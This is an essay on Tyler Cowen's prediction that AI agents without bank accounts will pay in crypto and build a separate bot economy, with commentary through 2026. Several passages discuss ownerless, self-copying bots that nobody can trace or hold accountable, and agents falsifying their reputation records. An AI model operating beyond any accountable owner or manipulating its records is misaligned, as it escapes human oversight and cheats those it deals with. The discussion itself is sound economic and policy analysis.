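# Tyler Cowen's prediction that AI agents will pay with cryptocurrency

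## Cowen on crypto and AI before June 2023

In *What's the Best Use for Crypto?* (2023), a Bloomberg column, Tyler Cowen predicted that banks would be unwilling to open accounts for AI agents (AI systems that can take actions, such as buying a service, as well as answer questions), so the agents would use cryptocurrency as their main money. He expected these agents, which he calls bots, to build their own economy, with its own coins, courts and companies. Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University, and the London School of Economics (2023) introduced him that month as director of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at the university.

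Cowen developed this idea over about seven months, starting from a more modest one in which a human owns the crypto and the AI only operates the software.

### One purchase, two kinds of money

Suppose an AI agent has to get a report into Portuguese, and an online service will do it for two dollars.

With ordinary money, the two dollars sit in a bank account. Money Stuff described a dollar in *Crypto, Clearing and Credit* (2022) as essentially an entry on a bank's ledger. The entry records the bank's debt to the account holder. The bank must by law identify the holder before opening the account, a duty that bankers call "know your customer", or KYC. People and businesses can prove their identity with documents, but an AI has none. The Block described this obstacle in *Bernstein says crypto micropayments are key to avoiding AI financial economy bottleneck*. Cowen calls such an agent "unbanked",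 a word economists normally use for poor households. The agent can still buy its translation if a human owner lets it draw on the owner's card or account within set limits. In such a delegated payment, the human remains the bank's customer.

Crypto, by contrast, is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single bank keeps. A Bitcoin is an entry on that ledger, not anybody's debt. To hold crypto, the agent needs a wallet, which is software containing a secret key. Whoever has the key can spend the money. Any computer can generate a new key in a moment, and nobody asks for a name. People have always found this a nuisance. According to QOSHE's *Why Crypto Is Obsessed With AI Agents*, they have to memorize a twelve-word phrase and understand "gas" fees, and they lose their money forever if they paste in the wrong address.

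Bitcoin's price fluctuates a lot, which makes it awkward for a two-dollar purchase. The agent might instead pay with a stablecoin, a token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Circle, which issues the large stablecoin USDC, is a licensed money transmitter and not a bank, according to the blog Moneyness (2023), and in May 2023 USDC carried no deposit insurance and paid no interest. A stablecoin therefore makes the money depend on a regulated company again, although the agent can receive the coins without opening an account there.

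The agent also has to trust a translator it knows nothing about. It could put the payment into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves assets automatically when set conditions are met. The newsletter writer arcove, in *Cores and Seams*, compares this to a vending machine that releases a chocolate bar once the money goes in. The program can confirm that a file arrived, but it can't easily check whether the Portuguese is good.

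In the same deal, the translator might also issue an NFT, a unique blockchain token that records who owns a particular item, here perhaps the finished text. Cowen reported that critics saw NFTs as "little more than a blockchain-based receipt", and buyers did not necessarily get any intellectual property with them. The translation service itself could be a DAO, a decentralized autonomous organization, instead of an ordinary company. A DAO's rules and funds sit in smart contracts, and its token holders vote on what it does. DSHR's Blog (2023), written by a sceptic, objected that tokens of this kind are plainly securities and fall under the American securities regulator.

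Web 3.0 is the name for the programme of running internet services on blockchains and recording ownership there instead of in a company's database.

### Crypto after FTX

By the time Cowen made his prediction, few people outside the industry wanted to hear about any of this. Bitcoin had reached nearly $69,000 in November 2021, and Sherwood News' *AI reaches crypto status with celebrity sponsorships* recalls athletes pledging to take their salaries in it and four crypto companies buying Super Bowl advertisements a few months later. In 2022, a series of failures followed, including the bankruptcy of the investment firm Three Arrows Capital and the November collapse of FTX, a crypto exchange that investors had once valued at $32 billion. The mood had not recovered by the following summer. On 9 June 2023, the day Cowen's column appeared, Shin (2023), in *'It's not even good for money laundering'*,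 reported that Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, was calling Bitcoin a cult. Cowen opened the column by describing Web 3.0 as "one of this era's most discredited ideas" and added that its advocates had never quite managed to show a real-world use.

His own position was somewhere in between. In the video *Economist explains the two futures of crypto*, Cowen said that enthusiasts with grand plans made him sceptical, while people who dismissed crypto as a fraud made him bullish. He also granted that nobody yet knew how useful crypto would be. Some of his optimism rested on the people involved. In a conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, from which UnHerd published an extract, he praised crypto talent as international and "often so positive and so creative".

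In November 2022, while FTX was still collapsing, Cowen wrote a Bloomberg column about it, which he excerpted on his blog under the title *Can AI make crypto safer?* and which Advisor Perspectives reprinted in full. The column begins by claiming that the failures had been at intermediaries, while the blockchains underneath kept running smoothly. FTX was an intermediary, and so was Mt. Gox, the Japanese Bitcoin exchange that failed in 2014. Both stood between customers and their coins, much as a bank does. The allegation against FTX, that it had used depositors' money for other purposes, was an old one in finance.

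He expected governments to regulate the surviving intermediaries. Crypto was originally meant to lower the costs that banks and exchanges impose, but he thought the cost of reserve requirements and legal compliance could exceed those savings. People used intermediaries anyway because running a wallet is a chore, and a daunting one even for people who know finance or technology.

A user could tell an AI to open a wallet, send 0.1 Bitcoin to a brother, or convert everything into cash, and the AI would do the technical work. No company would hold the funds, so if the AI's maker went bankrupt, the money would still be in the user's wallet. Cowen answered the worry that the AI company might steal the money by arguing that people already trust their phones and computers with online banking, and that any firm caught diverting customers' money would soon be out of business and in court.

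That reply addresses the risk of a dishonest company, but not of an AI that sends money to the wrong brother. Such a mistake is harder to reverse with crypto than with the online banking Cowen compares it to, since there is no bank to ask for the money back. Cowen agreed with sceptics that after 13 years crypto still lacked clearly defined legal uses, but he answered that the equipment needed for electricity and the internet had also taken decades to catch up.

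In the November column, the user is a human who could have a bank account and the AI provides convenience, so the argument doesn't depend on banks refusing anyone. Cowen's later prediction required an AI that holds its own money, an idea he reached by considering tax.

### Bots that nobody owns

Cowen (2023) asked in an April 2023 column whether AI agents that do productive work should pay taxes. The column ran as *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI, Too* and also as *We're putting chatbots to work; that ought to be taxed*. He thought the obvious answer, taxing the agents' owners, would often fail because autonomous agents could already create further autonomous agents, and in many cases the income would have no human or corporate owner. One option, he wrote, was to let the bots work tax-free, as honeybees do. He also imagined Estonia or El Salvador offering their AIs' labour to the world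 at a tax rate of 5% or zero.

Three weeks later, on 9 May 2023, he put the question to Reid Hoffman in a conversation recorded for his podcast, the transcript of which appeared as *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023). Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor at the venture firm Greylock, had sat on OpenAI's board for some years and had just published a book written with GPT-4. In a column of the same date, *Who should be held liable for AI's harms?* (2023), Cowen argued against making AI companies pay for the damage their products do, reasoning that nobody blames the phone manufacturer when robbers plan a bank robbery by text message.

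Cowen asked whether there would be autonomous agents that earn money. Hoffman said it depended on the meaning of autonomous. Cowen meant agents that no one owns, such as a bot that someone builds to proofread for free and releases as a charitable gift. Hoffman listed autonomy, along with self-improving code, among the things developers should pursue only with care, and said he preferred AI that amplifies what people can do.

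Cowen set catastrophe aside and discussed useful bots, such as those that tell stories or comment on academic papers. He said the owner could sell such a bot to a shell corporation, which could then go under and leave the bot without an owner. "You can't actually stop autonomy, it seems to me," he said. Hoffman replied that he thought one of the earliest AI regulations would require every AI to be "provisionally owned and governed by some person", so that there is a chain of accountability. Otherwise, a person whose bots do both marketing and hacking could take credit for the marketing and disown the hacking.

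Cowen said there is always a thinly capitalized corporation. Hoffman pointed out that corporations have owners and boards of directors, who are human and answerable. Cowen replied that this accountability could fail if the owner died without a will, the company went bankrupt or gave the bot away, the bot came from Estonia and nobody could trace it, or something was encrypted. He said that bots that copy themselves would multiply "for Darwinian reasons", and that society would have to face questions about them even if it wanted to ban them.

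Death and bankruptcy are the weaker cases. When someone dies without a will, the law names heirs, and when a company goes bankrupt, its property goes to its creditors. So the bot still has a legal owner in both cases, although it may well go unclaimed. Encryption and untraceable origins are harder for Hoffman's rule that some person must answer for every AI, because the rule is of little use when the authorities cannot find that person. Cowen returned to this problem in an August 2026 essay with Sonia Farrell Pearson, which Broughel discusses in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*. The essay calls such agents "untethered" and again brings up dead creators and shell companies.

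Hoffman accepted that ownerless bots were possible. He said they could earn money and run themselves, and that a developer could set one up even with the tools of 2023. But he thought society should not grant them legal rights, or simply let them operate, while their safety was so uncertain. Cowen argued that human labour might be taxed at 40 percent while the bot pays nothing, so the bot undercuts the worker. "You'd rather legalize it, tax it, regulate it," he told Hoffman, and some government would do so even if the American one did not. Hoffman agreed about the tax but argued that it could fall on the bot's owner. If a bankrupt company's bot is earning money, he said, then the company is earning money, and governments know how to tax companies. He said that if a bot was rewriting itself in the wild, people should "capture it or kill it today".

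Cowen's proposal has a gap, because authorities who cannot trace a bot to an owner presumably cannot easily send it a tax bill. An untraceable bot would have no reason to come forward unless legal status offered something worth paying tax for, such as the right to enforce a contract. Legal scholars have since proposed a version with fewer gaps. A lecture summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes giving AI programs legal personhood, much like a corporation's, and taxing their income. But each program's corporate owner would place it in a separate corporate shell, so the program would have an owner from the start, which is closer to Hoffman's view than to Cowen's.

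Money first came up when Cowen asked, "Will bots rescue the demand for crypto?" He added, "What else will they use for money, right?" Hoffman said yes and recalled a talk he had given on crypto ten years earlier. He had said then that, even without language models, he could set up a bot that paid its server fees and everything else in crypto and wrote eulogies or praise to him forever.

The exchange takes up only a few lines of a long transcript, and the two men then turned to which government department should regulate AI. Still, Cowen's second question implies his later argument. If nobody owns the bot, nobody can lend it a card, and he assumes it will have no account of its own. Hoffman's eulogy machine supports only the weaker claim that a program could pay its bills in crypto if a hosting company accepted it, and leaves open whether a program would ever have to. It also shows that the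 idea of a bot supporting itself with crypto was about a decade old when Cowen took it up.

### The sceptics in early June 2023

People who had watched crypto closely had reason to distrust claims that AI would help it. On 3 June, Castor and Gerard (2023), two journalists and long-standing critics of the industry, wrote, "Half of crypto has been pivoting to AI." They called it the same grift, often with the same grifters. They cited the venture firm Sequoia Capital, which had published and then deleted a glowing profile of FTX's founder and now featured AI throughout its home page, and Paradigm, a crypto investor that had expanded into AI. They also quoted Jeremy Allaire, the head of Circle, saying that "AI and blockchains are made for each other." Allaire's company issues USDC, so he stood to gain if that were true. The writer Cory Doctorow had made a similar complaint on his site Pluralistic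 about Morgan Stanley, which promoted crypto as a growth opportunity throughout 2021 and 2022 and then valued the AI opportunity at $6 trillion.

Castor and Gerard did not mention Cowen, whose column appeared six days later. In September, *Crypto scam social science thoughts* (2023), from a statistics blog, named him and the author Michael Lewis among trusted intermediaries who had been "promoting or covering for crypto". That is harsh, because Cowen said openly that he did not know how useful crypto would be, though in the week of FTX's collapse he did blame the exchanges and not the technology.

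The criticism holds up well as an account of motives. It is less useful for judging whether the prediction is right, because whether banks will open accounts for software does not depend on who profits if they refuse. The critics also dismissed ChatGPT as "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete", a judgement that now looks wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, itself a large crypto investor, had found that about 1,000 workers had left crypto for AI startups since ChatGPT's launch, but that as many had come into crypto from other industries. The industry did keep looking for a new story, and by March 2026 Fortune (2026) was quoting Bloomberg on stablecoin companies that had found their "next growth narrative" in payments between AI agents.

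Cowen first presented his own version to an audience in London on 6 June 2023, in a lecture that the London School of Economics lists as *Economics, Hayek, and Large Language Models* (2023). According to one listener's short notes, posted as *Tyler Cowen: Hayek lecture*, he said that AI would have its own economy and its own laws. The notes' only words on what money it would use are "Maybe crypto." In the column, published three days later, he dropped the "maybe".

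## The June 2023 argument: bots without bank accounts will use crypto

Advisor Perspectives reprinted Cowen's June 2023 column in full, and Cowen excerpted its central paragraphs in his Marginal Revolution post *Web 3.0 has a future after all*.

His example is a charity that builds a bot to teach mathematics to underprivileged children and gives it away. The bot soon runs into expenses. Some jurisdictions may charge it licensing and registration fees. New teaching methods may be sold as add-ons, and if the bot works abroad, it may need a translation upgrade.

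Cowen wrote that AIs could easily make payments if they could have bank accounts, but he thought that unlikely "anytime soon". He didn't dispute critics' claim that dollars are more efficient than crypto, but answered that this doesn't help a bot that can't use dollars. An owner could give a bot access to a checking account or approve each expense, but he suspected that most people would rather let their bots act alone. He added that many bots would have no owner. He concluded that bots would adopt crypto as their "core medium of exchange", starting with existing assets such as Bitcoin and Ether.

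Cowen's argument is that bots will use crypto because it is the only money they can get, even if it is poor money. Payment and crypto companies later argued that card fees are also too high for payments of a few cents, but Cowen did not make that argument. Because his argument is about access, the usual complaints about crypto don't rebut it. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) warned readers about crypto promoters pushing their way into AI and said that nothing special about crypto tokens suited them to AI models. That may well be true, but Cowen claimed only that bots would be able to get them.

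### What the maths bot has to pay for

The claim that useful bots need money is weaker in Cowen's example than in general. The charity could pay the licence fee by bank transfer, since the fee is predictable and somebody there probably has to fill in the registration form anyway. It could buy translation by subscription. The bot needs access to money only for unplanned purchases, such as translation for a new pupil who speaks only Quechua.

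But much of an agent's value comes from making unplanned purchases. Cowen referred to "well-known arguments" that agents are often more efficient than tools, without repeating them. The basic idea is that a tool stops after each answer and waits for a person, while an agent acts, looks at the result and acts again. An agent that has to stop whenever something costs two dollars loses much of that advantage. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) quotes a source calling agents' inability to hold and spend money a "huge limiting factor". By November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), financial technology companies including Ramp and Mercury were giving agents corporate cards to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies. Cowen was right that agents would need to spend money, but these agents don't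 need crypto to do it.

Cowen did not address whether sellers would accept crypto. A bot with a wallet full of Bitcoin can buy only from sellers who take Bitcoin, and a government licensing office is very unlikely to. The bot would first have to sell its coins for dollars, but the companies that make such exchanges generally check their customers' identities too, so it would face the same obstacle there. Add-ons and translation are easier to buy, since the seller could be another bot with a wallet.

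### Why a bank would turn the bot away

Cowen gave two reasons why bots would remain without bank accounts. Banks were not ready for them, and the public would be outraged if a bank failed and the government had to bail out bot accounts.

Unreadiness rarely lasts when there is money to be made, and less than three years later Bloomberg published *AI's Money Bots Are Here and Everyone Wants to Handle Their Cash* (2026). The worry about bailouts was topical, because the American government had protected every depositor at the failed Silicon Valley Bank three months before the column, but it applies to few cases. If a charity sets aside money for its bot, that money still belongs to the charity, and few people would object to the government protecting it. The outcry would be over protecting deposits that bots owned themselves, and a government could avoid it by leaving those deposits uninsured.

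Identity checks, which Cowen did not mention, are a better reason than either. They apply even to small payments. Patrick McKenzie, a finance writer who used to work at the payments company Stripe, explained why to Cowen in October 2023, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Patrick McKenzie on Navigating Complex Systems (Ep. 201)*, though neither man mentioned bots. If people could easily send small amounts without proving who they are, they could also send a large amount by splitting it up, and regulators fear that this would help criminals, terrorists and tax evaders. Somebody sending $200 to Mexico therefore has to prove their identity, and a bank would be unlikely to waive the check for a bot paying two dollars. McKenzie, a long-time crypto sceptic, agreed with crypto's supporters that these rules impose enormous costs on society, but he disagreed with their remedy, which he saw as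 building a technical way round the laws and ignoring them.

The lack of legal personhood is a bigger obstacle. A bank account is both a contract and a debt, and each requires two parties with legal standing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an AI without legal personhood cannot be a defendant, so a bank could not sue a bot that overdrew its account. The bot could not sue to recover its deposit either. Even a bank that wanted bots as customers could not sign a contract with one. Cowen's own reasons could stop applying once a bank saw a profit in serving bots, but this obstacle will remain until legislators or courts change the law.

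These stronger reasons also don't fully support Cowen's conclusion. A bank has to identify its customer, but the customer can have someone else enter payments, as companies have always done with clerks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) covers Account for Agent, which the payments company Ant International introduced in September 2026. Despite the headline, it is a business account that agents can use to move money within set permissions. The payments are therefore delegated, and Cowen's premise that banks would not take bots as customers has held up so far.

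### Lending the bot an account

For any bot with an owner, then, the prediction depends on what the owner prefers. Cowen suspected that most people "would rather let the bots operate on their own", but he offered no survey and no example of an owner who had made that choice. He would have struggled to find many examples in June 2023, because few people had a bot that could spend money.

Hardly anyone seems to have responded to the column in print. *AI #15*, an edition of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter on AI, came out shortly before the column and quoted Cowen's London remark about "maybe crypto", but Mowshowitz commented on other parts of the lecture. The most important objection comes from people who were responding to Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, or to nobody in particular.

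In an interview with Decrypt, *Coinbase CEO* (2023), Armstrong said that agents would have to pay for services such as information, and that it was "hard to imagine" them paying each other with Visa. He added Cowen's reason, the lack of bank accounts, in 2024, when he announced the first crypto payment from one AI to another that Coinbase had seen. One AI had bought "tokens" from the other, meaning the pieces of text that language models produce. "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets," he wrote. Alex Tabarrok, who runs the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, quoted the announcement approvingly there in *Crypto is the Money for AIs* (2024).

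In March 2026 Armstrong gave the reason Cowen had left out, which was that agents cannot pass identity checks. FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026) pointed out that Coinbase had launched wallets for agents a month earlier, so Armstrong was also promoting a Coinbase product. Asianet Newsable reported that Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the rival exchange Binance, made a still larger forecast, that agents could make millions of times as many payments as people.

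David Birch (2024), who writes and speaks about digital finance, replied to Armstrong's 2024 version of the argument. He agreed that an AI cannot open a bank account for now, but wrote that "there's nothing to stop an AI from using a bank account" to pay or receive money. His example was BankGPT, a plug-in that Mike Kelly had built to link ChatGPT to his own bank account. Kelly used Britain's open banking system, which lets customers give outside software access to their accounts. The plug-in could report his balance, find transactions, discuss his budget and make payments.

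Birch also described Skyfire, a startup with a payment network for bots. Each bot gets a digital wallet with its own identifier, and a business deposits money for it to spend, sets limits and tracks the spending on a dashboard. Birch agreed with a former banker who expected "non-human customers" to be the biggest new thing in finance. But he said letting a bot look after his savings was quite different from giving it a bank account, and he left open how a bot would pass a bank's identity checks.

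Birch was content to let the agent use an account, but PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) questioned whether a company's agents should hold money at all. On this view, the finance department keeps the cash in one place and gives the software authority to commit the company to approved payments. The company's controls determine how much an agent may spend, with whom and for what purpose. They also select the means of payment at the last moment, such as a card, a bank transfer or a stablecoin. A multinational has reason to like this arrangement, since a thousand agents with separate wallets would leave small sums idle and give the accountants a thousand balances to reconcile.

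PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026) reports that Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has argued that purchases between businesses may suit agents because explicit rules tend to govern such purchases. A company that already has rules about who may order what, and for how much, can apply them to software.

A survey of the research, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), disputes the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking a person each time, but whoever runs the servers can still switch the agent off. The survey adds that automated payments do not require a blockchain, and that agents have already used ordinary financial systems through software. A blockchain can offer neutrality by treating an agent's payment the same as a human's, which matters most for agents that a bank or card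 company would want to block.

Cowen anticipated the point about shared accounts seventeen months before Birch made it, replying that owners would want to avoid the "risks and hassles". This is a good objection to the two arrangements he considered. A bot with full access to a checking account could empty it, and a bot that needs its owner's approval for every purchase saves the owner little effort. According to a policy article from the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, conventional online payments rely on human intervention and layers of security checks, which supports his point about hassle.

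Cowen did not consider an allowance, where the owner puts, say, fifty dollars on a card or in a separate account and lets the bot spend it without asking for approval. The owner can lose at most fifty dollars. A crypto wallet works in much the same way, because the bot can spend only what the owner has put in, so the allowance does as well as crypto on his two criteria.

McKenzie told Cowen that when a waitress or bank teller misuses a customer's card or account, the American system reimburses the customer, who is annoyed but loses no money. A crypto wallet lacks that protection. It is less clear whether the protection covers a foolish purchase by the cardholder's own bot. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes as legally unsettled whether account holders may choose an automated agent to exercise rights they already have, so Birch's "nothing to stop" is too strong. Kelly's plug-in showed that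 the technology works, but a company that dislikes bots might still be entitled to shut them out of its customers' accounts.

Later surveys give some idea of what owners want, though none included Cowen's question. In PYMNTS's *AI Shopping Agents Put New Pressure on Payments Companies* (2026), 48% of consumers were at least somewhat interested in having agents do their grocery shopping or plan their meals, and the same share would let one manage their subscriptions. These consumers are evidently willing to delegate, but the figures don't cover how they would want the agent to pay. Tearsheet cites a finding that 33.5% of consumers would rather link a digital wallet than give an AI platform their card details. This supports Cowen on the risks, but the digital wallet is presumably something like Apple Pay, which draws on the owner's card, so these consumers are choosing a safer way to let an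 agent pay with ordinary money.

Companies have been similarly cautious. PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash* describes finance departments that run new systems alongside the manual process before trusting them, and that bring in their auditors early. It reports that 70% of the firms surveyed used at least one AI tool to manage cash flow, and that finance chiefs were still deciding how much autonomy to grant. Mowshowitz's newsletter from the week of the column gives a hint about individuals. He thought people would hand authorization to an AI long before they gave it to a human assistant. He was worried about letting Google's Bard into his email, but he was definitely not going to let in anyone else. People like this want to hand over the work and keep some control, and a spending limit suits them better than a bot that acts entirely on its own.

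### Bots with nobody behind them

None of this helps a bot without an owner, because it has no one to lend it an account. Cowen thought there would be many such bots, possibly because people would not want to be liable for them. He asked readers whether they wanted to be indicted in some foreign country over something their bot had said or done. A month earlier, on Conversations with Tyler, Hoffman had insisted that every bot must have a human who is accountable for it.

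Giving up ownership is a doubtful defence. A prosecutor may well pursue the person who built and released the bot, whoever owns it now, and a court might treat a deliberate attempt to disown the bot as a sign of guilt. A charity that fears liability could also supervise its bot more closely or decide not to release it. The fear of liability that Cowen describes could therefore reduce the number of ownerless bots as easily as increase it.

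Some bots may lose their owners anyway, and the law has few ways to deal with them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers two arrangements short of personhood, but both fail when nobody can identify a human sponsor. The AI could be property, with an owner who is responsible for it, or something like a ward, with a guardian who manages its affairs.

The shopping assistants and company agents of 2026 have owners, so Birch and PYMNTS describe them correctly. Cowen describes an agent that nobody owns, or whose owner wants to stay hidden. His maths bot could exist with or without an owner. While the charity runs it, the charity can give it a card with a limit. But Cowen imagined that the charity would distribute the bot, and if copies end up running on strangers' computers after the charity has lost interest, no one will be left to hold the card. A wallet would then be the only practical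 way for a copy to keep money, which it could spend on translations until it ran out.

Even then, the bot has to find somebody who will trade with it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a procedure called Know Your Agent, in which a firm checks who operates an agent and which legal person is ultimately responsible for it. The firm also checks which wallets or accounts the agent can use, how much it may transfer and how to revoke its authority. A copy of the maths bot that nobody owns would fail the first of these checks, whatever money it offered.

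Legal reform could solve this problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats the lack of a sponsor as a reason to define a default legal status for the AI itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a fictional legal person called an A-corp, which the law would treat as a single actor even as its component parts change. An A-corp's owners would have to disclose themselves and publicly record any change of ownership. Either proposal might give banks somebody to sign a contract with, which would remove Cowen's main reason for bots to use crypto.

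## The separate AI economy Cowen expects, 2023 to 2026

In the second half of his June 2023 column, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, Cowen argued that bots trading with one another in crypto will need property rights and a way to settle disputes, as people do. He expected them to build both for themselves on blockchains, whereas proposals for AI personhood would bring them into the existing legal system. He predicted that Web 3.0 would make its comeback this way.

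### Coins the bots issue

He wrote that the bots might in time invent coins that suited them better than Bitcoin and Ether. He added that they might hold several coins at once to spread their risk, since they are presumably good with numbers. In January 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that bots would perhaps use Bitcoin at first and then evolve their own currencies.

In 2023, Cowen gave no reason beyond convenience for bots to issue coins when Bitcoin already existed. He offered one in March 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet* (2025). Cowen asked Dixon, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whether AIs trading with each other would prefer Bitcoin or stablecoins. Dixon didn't choose. His firm had just invested in stablecoin infrastructure for agents and had also funded Lightspark, which runs payments over Bitcoin.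 He said Bitcoin's volatility hardly matters when two machines can settle in milliseconds. That is true if the bot spends or sells the coins at once, but a bot that saves them between jobs bears the same risk as any other holder.

Cowen then wondered whether AIs would want either, because "the seigniorage from Bitcoin has gone to early humans". Seigniorage is the profit from issuing money. If millions of bots needed Bitcoin, they would push up its price, and the gain would go to people who bought it years ago. If bots issued a new token instead, they would collect that gain.

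The motive is plausible, but every bot has it. A bot that arrives a year later is as late to the first bots' coin as they were to Bitcoin, so it too would rather start a new one. Others also have to accept the new coin. Cowen told Patel that people can create new crypto assets more or less at will, but conceded that getting users to settle on one is a separate problem. Existing coins have a large advantage there.

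His idea is also hard to reconcile with his prediction that demand from bots would help sustain crypto prices. Bots would support the prices of Bitcoin and Ether as long as they held them, but those coins would lose much of that demand if the bots moved to their own.

In August 2026 Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, repeated the point about seigniorage but added that a currency issued by AIs is worthless to its holder unless it converts into things AIs can't provide for themselves, above all computing power, hardware and energy. People sell these for human money, so the bots would have to sell something to people to get it. Cowen had come close to this point in 2023, when he wrote that the bots' success would depend on the price of electricity and that they might trade electricity futures to protect themselves.

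### A dispute over a translation

Cowen's example of bot law again involves the bot that teaches mathematics. It buys a translation upgrade from another bot, finds the upgrade defective, and seeks a refund. Bots "cannot just show up at the Fairfax County Courthouse", he wrote, so before the sale they would agree on an arbitrator, typically a third bot. Sellers would accept arbitration because buyers who have some recourse trust sellers more. After a complaint, the arbitrator would examine the translation and record its ruling on a blockchain, "using smart contracts if need be".

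The hardest step is collecting the money. Suppose the upgrade cost forty dollars and the seller has already spent the money on computing. The blockchain permanently records that the buyer is owed forty dollars, but the seller's wallet is empty. In their 2026 essay, Cowen and Pearson discuss this difficulty as the "judgment-proof problem", a term from the economist Steven Shavell. Liability deters someone only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. A bot is a worse debtor than a poor person because it can open a new wallet and keep trading under another name.

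The bots could avoid this by locking up the money beforehand. The buyer pays the forty dollars into a smart contract, which releases it to whichever side the arbitrator names. Existing technology can do this, and strangers would need the smart contract nearly every time. However, the seller must wait for its money, and the contract covers only the price. If the bad translation taught two hundred children the wrong method for long division, a forty-dollar refund would cover little of the damage, and the seller would have to post a larger deposit to cover the rest.

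In Cowen's scheme, the arbitrator judges the quality of the work and the contract carries out the decision. This could work well for a translation, because the arbitrator can read the text. It is harder when the dispute depends on something that happened elsewhere, such as whether the pupils ever received their lessons, because the arbitrator must then rely on reports from two parties who both want to win.

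A bot arbitrator may also make the same mistakes as the bots it judges. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in their survey chapter *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than human errors, because many agents are copies of one another. If the translator and the arbitrator run on the same model, the arbitrator could easily approve the sentences the translator got wrong, so the buyer has good reason to insist on an arbitrator that runs on a different model.

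Reputation is an easier way to enforce rulings. If everyone can see that a seller ignored a ruling, others can refuse to deal with it. Hadfield and Koh describe record-keeping as a standard way to sustain cooperation, but they warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite a model in which cooperation always breaks down when long-lived players can manipulate their records. A blockchain helps Cowen's case because its entries are very hard to delete, but a seller that cheats can still start again with a new wallet.

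### Names, companies and liability

NFTs might make it more expensive for a bot to start again under a new name. Cowen expected some bots to buy symbolic goods and register their ownership on a blockchain, either to advertise or to establish an identity. A maths bot with many rivals, for example, might put up a website illustrated with images of Newton and Leibniz. Cowen did not explain why a bot would pay much for a blockchain receipt, but one good reason is that it would then have an identity worth protecting. If cheating a customer of forty dollars meant abandoning a thousand-dollar identity, the bot would have some reason to behave honestly. By 2024 he was giving NFTs a larger role, telling Patel that they would be the first basis of "an entire property rights system".

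The drawback is that the owner of an NFT can sell it, so a bot could trade honestly for a year and then sell its reputation to a swindler. Hadfield and Koh leave open whether agents should be allowed to sell their records.

Cowen was less sure about DAOs. He had yet to see a human-run one succeed at a significant scale, perhaps because people need more authority, or because somebody with 51% of the votes is in charge. He wrote that the bots had read about these failures and might try again, and that their corporations could end up more democratic than human ones. This is the weakest part of the column. Bots that had read about the 51% problem would still face it, because a rich bot can buy most of the tokens. Giving each bot one vote would be worse, since a bot can copy itself to get more votes. Cowen and Pearson later met the same difficulty in telling agents apart. They write that an agent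 is a loop of code that calls a language model, and the same code can call several models, so it isn't clear where one agent stops and the next begins.

Dixon had a more modest idea for a DAO, which he had discussed half-seriously with his partner Marc Andreessen. It would work like a university endowment, with an AI investing the money and giving grants. People would presumably supply the first funds. Cowen asked whether Dixon would consider a funding proposal from an AI. Dixon said an AI couldn't yet open a bank account or send money. "They'll do it with crypto," Cowen replied, "and maybe this is two years from now." That would be about March 2027.

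The column also describes bots limiting their liability by contract. Anyone hiring a bot would agree not to sue it for more than a fixed sum, though the two sides might agree on a tougher standard for dangerous work. Cowen expected these private rules to develop much faster than human company law, which might eventually draw on them.

A contract of this kind binds only those who accept it. If a bot hired to tidy one firm's database deletes another firm's, the second firm never agreed to any limit on liability. Shareholders in an ordinary company are protected even against claims by strangers because legislators gave them that protection. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes that the law offer AI agents similar protection as a reward for registering, and that courts be able to remove it in cases of abuse. His registry would run on a blockchain, a technology Cowen also favors, but the state would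 provide the legal protection.

### How large and how separate

Cowen wrote that the parallel economy "may be only a small percent of GDP", and he told Patel that it would start quite small and grow. He also expected it to mix with the human economy. People who wanted to donate to the maths bot or hire bots would need some crypto.

Patel suggested that AIs might build separate infrastructure because people are slow and awkward to deal with. Cowen disagreed because he expected people to have AI assistants that would deal with the bots for them. If he needed a proofreader, he would tell his assistant to hire an AI and "pay them with whatever". So the bots would have their own money and courts, but a good part of their economy would be people buying services through software, which is less exotic than the column makes it sound.

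Payment figures are a poor guide to the size of this AI economy. Dixon cited a Visa dashboard that showed $3.5 trillion in stablecoin transactions in one month. At that rate, the yearly total would be $42 trillion, which is more than American GDP. But a payment total counts the same dollar every time it changes hands, while GDP counts the value of what people and firms produce. Two bots could raise the payment total by passing one coin back and forth, without adding anything to GDP.

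In July 2023, Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, asked readers in BitMEX's *Moai* to believe that the AI-powered economy would be "in the trillions of dollars within the decade". World output was a little over $100 trillion that year, so a few trillion would be a few percent of it, which is close to Cowen's forecast if Cowen meant world GDP. Hayes also wrote that Ether's price should skyrocket if people came to believe him, and that he would try to profit from it.

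In his Hayek lecture in London that June, Cowen mentioned the AI economy and gave reasons not to fear an AI takeover. According to one listener's notes, *Tyler Cowen: Hayek lecture*, he said that decentralised systems are hard to take over, that AI can't work in physical space, and that people and AI would adapt to each other as humans and dogs had. He told Patel that he pictured many parties competing, while AI "doomers" pictured little people facing a big monster that keeps growing.

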